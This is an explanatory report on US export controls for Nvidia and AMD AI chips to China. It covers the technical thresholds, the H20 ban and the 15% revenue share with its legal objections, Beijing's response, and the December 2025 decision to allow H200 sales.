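# The 2026 US approval of Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X exports to China

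## AI chips and US export licenses before 2025

On January 13, 2026, the US Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule, officials review applications to ship the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. A presidential proclamation signed the next day put a 25% import tariff on the same chips, which have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

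The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes export controls and issues export licenses. Since 2022 it has used a few technical measurements to determine which chips need a license for export to China, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just under the limits. The 2026 rule uses one of these measurements and adds another.

### Training, inference and memory

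An AI chip is a processor built to multiply numbers and add up the results many trillions of times a second. A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange partial results throughout. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a user's question. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

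Training depends most on computing speed, because the chips process many tokens together and use each weight they fetch from memory in many multiplications before needing the next one. During inference, by contrast, the chip has to read essentially all the weights of an ordinary model for each token it produces.

A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte per parameter, fills 70 gigabytes. According to Nvidia, the H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 15 milliseconds. The calculation requires roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which the H200 can do in less than a tenth of a millisecond. A chip serving one user would therefore spend over 99% of its time waiting for data. Operators get around this by batching, which means answering many users in the same pass through the weights. But each conversation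 also takes up memory, so memory capacity limits the batch size.

The H200 has the same peak computing speed as its predecessor, the H100, so comparing them helps show how memory affects performance. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's datasheet, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Meta's Llama 2 70B model 1.9 times as fast. Memory bandwidth rose only 1.4 times, and much of the remaining gain presumably comes from batching, since Nvidia ran 32 requests at once on the H200 and 8 on the H100. Nvidia chose those settings and labels the results preliminary, so the 1.9 figure is better read as a favorable case than as an average.

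### How an export license works

US law lets BIS keep a list of controlled goods and require a license to send them to particular countries. The controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on US technology or software, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. According to the National Law Review, a license application identifies the exporter; the item, its technical specifications and quantity; the buyer and any other recipients, and who owns them; and how the buyer will use the goods. Applicants include contracts, purchase orders and datasheets as supporting documents.

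The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the US export regulations, sets the timetable for reviewing license applications. BIS has nine days from registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments. The departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Defense and State are particularly interested in goods that the US controls for "regional stability", a category that includes AI chips, while Energy looks mainly at nuclear risks. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection, and one that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis.

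If the departments disagree, the application climbs a ladder:

1. The chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides, within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations.
2. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes by majority.
3. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs and which also votes by majority.
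4. The head of a department that is still in the minority can take the matter to the president.

A license application must be decided or referred to the president within 90 days. The process can take longer because the limit doesn't count time BIS spends checking a foreign buyer, waiting for assurances from a foreign government, or negotiating conditions with the applicant. An applicant facing denial has 20 days to respond. A license covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application. A false statement in the application voids the license from the start, and BIS can revoke any license without notice.

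Each department makes an independent recommendation, but BIS's data systems do not give the departments easy access to everything the government knows about whether the parties to an export are legitimate and reliable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

These steps are the same for every application, but the license review policy, which sets officials' starting point, varies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the particular buyer, product and use. BIS can still refuse the application, but it doesn't need an exceptional reason to approve it.

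The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was the first rule to control AI chips as a class. It set a presumption of denial for most license applications involving China. It made an exception for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China owned by companies from the US or certain friendly countries. For those applications, officials would consider the level of technology, the factory's customers and its compliance plans.

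License review policy also affects whether companies apply. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the switch to case-by-case review would add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect to be refused.

### Total processing performance and DRAM bandwidth

To control chips by power, BIS needs a number that a manufacturer can't change by relabeling a product. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that tightened the 2022 controls:

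TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is the calculation D = A × B + C, the basic step in running a neural network. Datasheets conventionally count it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 to match the "trillions of operations per second" that a manufacturer advertises. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip contains several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

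Multiplying by bit length makes speeds for different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Chips can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, since the numbers are half as long. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both have a TPP of 4,800.

For the H200 there is a trap in the datasheet. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but a footnote applies to that figure: it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips over zeros that developers have arranged in a set pattern. BIS counts only dense calculations, with no skipping. The dense rate is half the advertised one, about 989 trillion, and the sum then goes as follows:

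- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- at 64 bits, which scientific simulations use, 67 × 64 = 4,288

The H200's TPP is therefore about 15,800, well below the January 2026 rule's ceiling of 21,000. Multiplying the advertised 16-bit figure by 16 gives nearly 31,700, which would wrongly put the chip far above the ceiling.

TPP does not account for memory, so the 2026 rule also measures total DRAM bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory chips, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The total includes both the stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the processor's package and any memory chips outside it. The H200 has a total DRAM bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the rule's ceiling is 6,500. The 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds did not include memory bandwidth, and this omission influenced the design of the last of the chips Nvidia built for China in those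 years.

### The 2022 controls, the A800 and the H800

The US government imposed the first restriction by notifying the companies directly. On August 31, 2022, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to send its A100 chip, and the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022) reported that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia expected to lose up to $400 million in sales.

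On October 7 BIS turned this into a general rule. The agency said it was acting because China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up battlefield decisions, and run mass surveillance. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, was at least 4,800. That product is an early version of TPP. The A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a 600 GB/s link and a product of about 4,990.

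The rule included link speed because training a model too large for one chip means splitting it across many, and slow connections leave those chips idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either threshold. Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed, cut its link to 400 GB/s, and sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, whose link runs at 900 GB/s, and called that version the H800. The H800's computing score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but Nvidia could sell it in China without applying for a license.

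### The 2023 tightening and the H20

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Slower links between chips evidently reduced performance somewhat, but developers could still use the chips for training.

The revised rule dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review (2023) noted. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a data-center chip under control, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. To stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several small ones, BIS also added a measurement called performance density. This is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 add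 up to 4,800, but under a test of TPP alone, all three could have been exported to China freely. The new rule controlled a data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 if its density reached 5.92, which at that TPP means any chip smaller than about 270 square millimeters.

BIS also set up a lower tier for moderately powerful data-center chips. It covered chips with a density under 5.92 that had either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for objections. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers were exempt unless their TPP reached 4,800.

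The rule also extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. License applications for China, Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo, still faced a presumption of denial, while those for most other destinations got a presumption of approval. Nvidia reported in its *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* (2024) that data center sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter that ended in January 2024 because of the licensing requirements.

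Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its computing speed is usually given as 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. The H20 uses the same Hopper processor as the H100 and H200, which measures about 814 square millimeters. Dividing the TPP by that area gives a density of about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. By limiting the speed of a very large chip, Nvidia passed both tests and needed neither a license nor a notification.

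| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 4,990 | 600 | up to about 2,000 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | about 4,990 | 400 | up to about 2,000 | free | controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | controlled | controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | free | controlled |
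| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | about 4,000 | free | free |

In December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that US companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as they kept back the most powerful ones (quoted in Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

As the table shows, Nvidia restored the full 900 GB/s link speed in the H20 because BIS no longer measured links. BIS had never measured memory, so Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's computing speed, which made it a poor substitute for training, but it was good for inference. One pass through the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example takes about 18 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100, so the H20 could generate text slightly faster for a single user. The H100 is faster with large batches, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

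Nvidia did not need a license to export the H20 to China until April 9, 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the US government told it that day that it needed a license to export to China the H20 or any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two.

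## The H20 ban and the 15% revenue share, April to November 2025

### The April license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the US government imposed a license requirement on the H20 by notifying Nvidia directly, as it had done with the A100 in 2022. According to Nvidia, the notice covered shipments to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the rest of Country Group D:5, as well as sales to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. Officials said the chip might end up in a supercomputer in China. On April 14, they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

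The concern about supercomputers arose because the H20's fast links let a buyer combine many of these slow chips into one large machine. Nellis and Freifeld reported on April 15, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the government had also restricted AMD's MI308, another chip designed for China.

The license requirement worked as a ban that spring, though it was not formally one. Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had committed to buy. The charge was less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected because it could reuse some of the materials. This does not include lost sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It forecast total revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter and said the figure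 would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction, which would have made the H20 about one-seventh of revenue.

AMD's loss was smaller. In its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), AMD put the charge for the MI308 at about $800 million.

Nvidia (2025) reported in August that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter to July, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge. It sold none to customers based in China that quarter.

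### The July reversal

On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that H20 licenses would be granted. The government had justified the April restriction on national security grounds, but it relaxed the restriction as part of trade negotiations with China. The two countries had agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva in May, and in London in June they negotiated over China's restrictions on rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had put the chips into the deal on magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a bargaining chip from the same talks.

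Lutnick also gave a strategic reason, which Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* summarized as keeping China dependent on US technology. The idea is that moving software written for Nvidia chips to other chips takes a lot of work, so a Chinese developer who can buy an H20 has less reason to help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, improve its chips. Lutnick told CNBC that the US should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

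In late July, 20 security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick to ask him to restore the restriction. They argued that the H20 was a strong chip for inference, which was becoming more important to AI progress. They had the stronger technical argument, given the H20's fast memory. It is harder to test whether selling the chip would slow Huawei down, and Beijing's response soon made that question less pressing.

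The government did not issue licenses immediately after the assurance. It started reviewing H20 applications only in late July, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of Nvidia's August earnings call. Officials described the Commerce Department's backlog as the worst in decades, Quartz reported. On August 5 AMD left the MI308 out of its sales forecast because its applications were still under review, and its shares fell about 5%, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

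### The 15% arrangement

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House on August 6. Within days the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licenses, and news broke that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Egypt Independent called it "an unprecedented quid pro quo". Trump confirmed the arrangement on August 11. He said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down.

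The share applied only to the H20 and the MI308, not to other products the companies sold in China, such as Nvidia's gaming chips or AMD's PC processors. For each licensed sale, the exporter would owe the US government 15% of the price its Chinese customer paid. The administration did not publish terms for when the companies would pay, which account the money would go to, or what would happen if an exporter did not pay. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on August 12 that the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and the legality.

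At the $8 billion in quarterly sales Nvidia had expected in the spring, a 15% share would have been $1.2 billion a quarter. Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter to April, excluding the H20 charge, was about 71%, and on a product with that margin, 15% of revenue is about a fifth of the gross profit. But Nvidia had already written off much of its H20 stock, so keeping 85% of the price of those chips was attractive if the alternative was to sell nothing in China.

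Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China. Previously, exporters had to persuade officials that a sale was safe enough to allow. A payment does not make a chip safer in the hands of a Chinese buyer, and critics in both parties objected that the government was putting a price on national security. Trump answered that the H20 was obsolete, so the US was giving up little.

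The companies probably never owed the money. Fortune quoted Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as saying on August 27 that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement". AMD wrote much the same about the MI308 in its 2025 annual report, after it had started shipping the chip. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was ready to pay. No payment by either company is publicly known.

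Nvidia seems to have refused more firmly than its public statements suggested. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that Trump had negotiated the government's share with Huang in person, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, whose account appears in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026). Teter also said he had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay because he saw no legal basis for it, according to *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (News Made Clear, 2026), which relied on a report by the news channel MS NOW. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit what Trump said about the bargaining in August 2025 and Kress's careful wording about an expectation. If they are right, the press was wrong to report that Nvidia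 had agreed to a binding 15% payment.

### The two legal objections

The first objection is constitutional. Article I, Section 9 provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states, which depended on crop exports, had insisted on the clause in 1787, and the Supreme Court has read it strictly. In *United States v. International Business Machines* (1996), the Court barred the government from taxing insurance on goods being shipped abroad, even though the same tax applied to other insurance.

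The government can still charge exporters a fee for a service, but the fee has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbor charge as it applied to exports. The government had called it a fee for using the ports, but the charge was a percentage of the cargo's value, which the Court held is a poor measure of how much a shipper uses a port. The 15% share has the same defect, because reviewing a license for $100 million of chips does not cost the government $15 million.

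Defenders of the revenue share argued that the companies had volunteered, so the payment was a contract and not a tax. This argument is weak if the licenses depended on the payment, since courts generally do not let the government require someone to give up a constitutional protection in return for a permit. Their stronger argument was that the Export Clause protects only goods exported "from any State". TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and an H20 can travel from there to China without entering the US, so the clause arguably does not cover it.

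The second objection looks harder to answer than the first, and it applies wherever the chips come from. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licenses, provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application, with no exception for fees an applicant pays willingly. The government could argue that it was charging for the sale and not for the application, since a company that received a license and sold nothing would owe nothing. But Trump had described the 15% as his price for approving the sales, which makes it hard to separate the payment from the license.

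No court has ruled on either of them. A lawsuit generally needs a plaintiff whom the payment has harmed, and the obvious candidates were Nvidia and AMD, which needed the administration's goodwill for their next licenses. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of revenue "may subject us to litigation" and could help competitors that did not have to pay, according to Fortune. In December 2026, Meeks told reporters, "They were trying to do something illegal" (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

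### Beijing discourages the H20

The Chinese government began to push back before the US issued the first license. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let someone track it or shut it off remotely. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for chips that can report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

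In August Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from buying the H20, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported. In some of the notices, they asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported that senior officials had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. That may have affected the timing of the notices, but Beijing had been trying for years to build a domestic chip industry, and H20 sales took business from Huawei and other Chinese chip companies.

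Later in August, Nvidia told some of its suppliers to stop work on the H20. But Kress said on the August call that Nvidia could still ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if the geopolitical problems eased. The company left those sales out of its forecast.

In September, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. The same week, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit the US limits. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking ports for Nvidia chips.

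In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on November 19, Kress said H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October, out of total revenue of $57 billion. H20 sales had been $4.6 billion two quarters earlier. She said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. These two causes are hard to separate, since Beijing was discouraging purchases partly to help Nvidia's competitors there. US licensing also limited sales somewhat, because only some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licenses. But Kress's earlier estimate of $2 billion to $5 billion suggests that the licenses allowed far more than $50 million in sales, and that the main obstacle by then was in China.

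The total hardly grew after that. According to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, the August 2025 licenses brought in about $60 million in total H20 revenue. The government's 15% share would have been about $9 million.

AMD did better, receiving licenses for some Chinese customers and starting shipments in the last quarter of 2025. It sold about $390 million of MI308s to China that quarter, according to AMD, and reversed about $360 million of its earlier charge. AMD had not included the sales in its forecast, according to GamesBeat's *AMD reports $10.3B in Q4 revenues, up 34% as AI drives sales*. Sun (2026) reported that the company expected only about $100 million more in the following quarter. A 15% share of the $390 million would be $58.5 million.

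AMD therefore sold over six times as much under its licenses in one quarter as Nvidia did under its own in about half a year. Beijing's discouragement was evidently not a complete ban on American AI chips. Chinese regulators had directed their public complaints at Nvidia, which may have left buyers freer to choose AMD chips, but neither Beijing nor AMD has explained the difference.

### Blackwell and the autumn trade talks

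While the H20 went unsold, attention moved to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Trump had said on August 11 that he might allow the sale of a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Nvidia was already developing a Blackwell chip for China, which press reports called the B30A. It would have had about half the computing speed of Nvidia's best Blackwell product, but still far more than the H20.

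Meanwhile, the trade truce nearly collapsed. At the end of September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On October 9 China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Negotiators worked out a settlement in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30.

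Trump said on the way there that he expected to talk to Xi about Blackwell. Afterwards he said they had discussed chips, that China would talk to Nvidia about purchases, and that "we're not talking about the Blackwell". The Wall Street Journal later reported that senior advisers, including Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had urged him before the meeting not to offer Blackwell.

The settlement affected the chip trade only indirectly. The US suspended its new ownership rule and China suspended its October rare-earth controls, each for a year. The White House said China would also end its investigations of US semiconductor companies. Neither government announced an agreement on sales of AI chips, and China did not publicly promise to let its companies buy the H20.

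In an interview broadcast on November 2, Trump said China could deal with Nvidia but could not have its most advanced chips. Two days later, Leavitt said the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell chips to China "at this time". Bessent suggested that sales might become possible in one or two years, once Nvidia had several better products. Under that approach, a chip could become exportable once Nvidia had released better ones, whereas the 2022 and 2023 rules had used fixed thresholds.

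For the time being, Nvidia had no chip that both governments would accept in quantity. *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Nvidia's data center chip sales to China were essentially nil and that the company expected no change in the quarter then under way.

### Lessons for Washington, Nvidia and Beijing

The episode showed the administration that companies would discuss paying for access, but that it had no sound legal way to collect the money. A president has much more authority to tax imports than exports, and in January 2026 the administration replaced the revenue share with an import tariff. At the spring's rate of sales, 15% would have raised over a billion dollars a quarter, but Chinese officials could reduce that to almost nothing by telling Chinese companies not to order.

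Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the quarter to January 2026 assumed no data center computing revenue from China. It continued to lobby the US and Chinese governments, since it now needed permission from both, and argued in Washington that it needed a more competitive product than the H20.

Beijing had found that it could deter most buyers of a chip without publishing a ban, by using notices, summonses and customs checks. Officials could tighten or relax these measures without repealing anything. The dates only partly support the idea that refusing the H20 also won China a better offer. Trump was talking about Blackwell by October, but he had first mentioned a weakened version on August 11, when the campaign against the H20 had barely started.

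The H20 was also fairly easy to refuse. Chinese developers wanted it for inference, but it was poor for training, and Huawei already sold chips with higher rated performance. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP, so refusing it would hurt those developers considerably more.

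## The December 2025 decision to allow the H200, and the case for and against it

### The announcement of December 8

Less than three weeks after Nvidia reported that H20 sales had almost stopped, President Trump decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China. Lutnick had said on November 24 that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the decision himself, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Nvidia had been pushing to sell China a version of Blackwell, and some officials saw the H200 as a compromise, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

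On December 8, Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries. Under the other main terms, quoted in *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025), the US government would receive 25%, and the "same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. The deal excluded Blackwell and Rubin, the generation due to follow Blackwell. The Commerce Department was still settling the details.

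Trump did not say what the 25% was a share of. A White House spokesperson said it would be an import tax on the chips, which would travel from Taiwan to the US for a security review before going on to China. Trump also wrote that he had informed Xi, who "responded positively". Beijing had not publicly accepted or rejected the H200 when Transport Topics reported on the matter later that month.

In the same post, quoted by Gizmodo, Trump blamed the Biden administration for forcing companies to build "degraded" products "that nobody wanted". But Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction.

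The post did not itself allow any exports. The H200 stayed under a presumption of denial until BIS changed its rule in January.

### The smuggling case

On the day of Trump's post, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled the same chip to China (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). Investigators called the case Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty in October.

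Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They alleged that people working for Gong replaced Nvidia's labels on chips in US warehouses with labels from an invented company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers then described the chips as generic computer parts. The government seized more than $50 million worth of chips.

The prosecution did not legally conflict with the new policy, because an exporter still needs a license for the H200 and these men had none. But the prosecutors' reasons were awkward for the White House. The US attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications". A group of Democratic senators led by Elizabeth Warren soon wrote to Lutnick and reminded him of his statement at his confirmation hearing that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us" (Office of Senator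 Ron Wyden, 2025).

### Huawei's strength as a reason to sell

The administration's case began with an assessment of Huawei. A person familiar with the deliberations described it to Bloomberg, whose report Climateer Investing's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) quotes. Trump concluded that selling the H200 carried less risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Officials judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend chips, to be as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips.

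They also concluded that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. This was a large change from earlier in 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*).

If Huawei was that strong, refusing to sell the H200 would deny China little. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed both parts of the assessment in a letter to Lutnick on December 12. He accepted that the CloudMatrix outperformed the NVL72, but pointed out Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do it. Comparing two machines also leaves out how many each country can build, and he considered total computing power the decisive factor in AI development.

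Moolenaar cited a finding by the analysis firm TechInsights that the main components of the 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before the Commerce Department intervened. Huawei would now have to make the 910C in China, and Moolenaar doubted that it could do so at scale. He asked Lutnick to provide, by January 15, the evidence behind the decision.

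The forecast of a few million chips can be checked against Huawei's 2026 output, though outsiders have to estimate that output and their estimates differ widely. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that Huawei had just had its best year ever and had shipped "millions" of chips, without saying which ones he was counting. David Feith, who handled technology policy on Trump's National Security Council, cited a much lower estimate in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to a Senate committee (Feith 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei's output for 2026 would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, which would make the estimate roughly 300,000 to 1.3 million Huawei chips.

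Neither source is neutral. Huang wants to sell chips in China, and Kapoor reports that Alex Stapp of the Institute for Progress called the H200 decision a "massive own goal". But the think tank gave a range that others can check, while the only evidence Huang gave Patel was Huawei's record year.

The two sides agree that China has plenty of electricity but disagree about whether its factories can make enough chips to use it. Huang argued that China has so much spare power that it can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. Moolenaar quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". If Chinese factories can't make enough chips, the H200 fills the main gap in China's AI industry; otherwise it is only a convenience.

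### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

In July 2025, when Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted", he also said the US should stay "one step ahead of what they can build, so they keep buying our chips", according to Quartz. Kessler gave a milder version of this reason for the H200, saying in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

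Huang made the argument most fully in his interview with Patel. He said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that Chinese companies contribute more open models, which anyone can download and run, than companies in any other country. Developers tune a model to the chips they have. Most of these models now run best on Nvidia chips because their makers used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If Chinese developers had to use Huawei chips, their models would run best on those, and customers in India, the Middle East or Africa who wanted the models would have a reason to buy Huawei chips too. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, released a model on Huawei chips first.

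Patel replied that AI companies can and do switch chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. He added that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies built competing cars and phones anyway. Huang answered that computing is different from cars, because moving software to another chip takes so much work that most people avoid it.

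Huang seems right about small users, who download a model and want it to work immediately. Patel's example is more relevant to large developers, which can pay engineers to rewrite software. The Chinese government can also push these developers to do so, and it had already shown with the H20 that it was willing to override what Chinese buyers wanted.

Former officials of both parties objected because of Beijing's intentions. Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, called the addiction theory a myth in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) quoted Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had told Chinese state media six days earlier that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Wei said that China would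 remain determined to innovate independently even if it bought Nvidia chips.

Jon Finer, who held Pottinger's old post under President Biden, testified at the same hearing that he knew of no evidence that China would slow its own chip program if it could buy better American chips (Finer, 2026, *Written Statement of Jon Finer*). Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist, agreed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, writing that Beijing buys technology now to learn from it and build its own later.

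Huang replied that the controls had made things worse. He told Patel that by forcing Nvidia out, the US had accelerated China's chip industry and pushed its developers toward Chinese designs. Feith answered that China had come to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable US export controls. His examples show that Beijing pursues self-reliance whether or not Washington restricts exports, but they don't rule out Huang's claim that the restrictions sped it up.

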